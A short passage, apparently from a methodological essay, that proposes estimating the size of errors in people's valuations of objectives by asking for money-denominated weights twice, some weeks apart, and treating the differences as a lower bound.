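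The experimenter would still be inventing the size of the errors. To get a realistic figure, they could ask people how much each objective matters, in a common unit such as money, and ask again some weeks later. The differences between the two answers would give a lower bound on the size of the errors, since people may make the same mistake twice.
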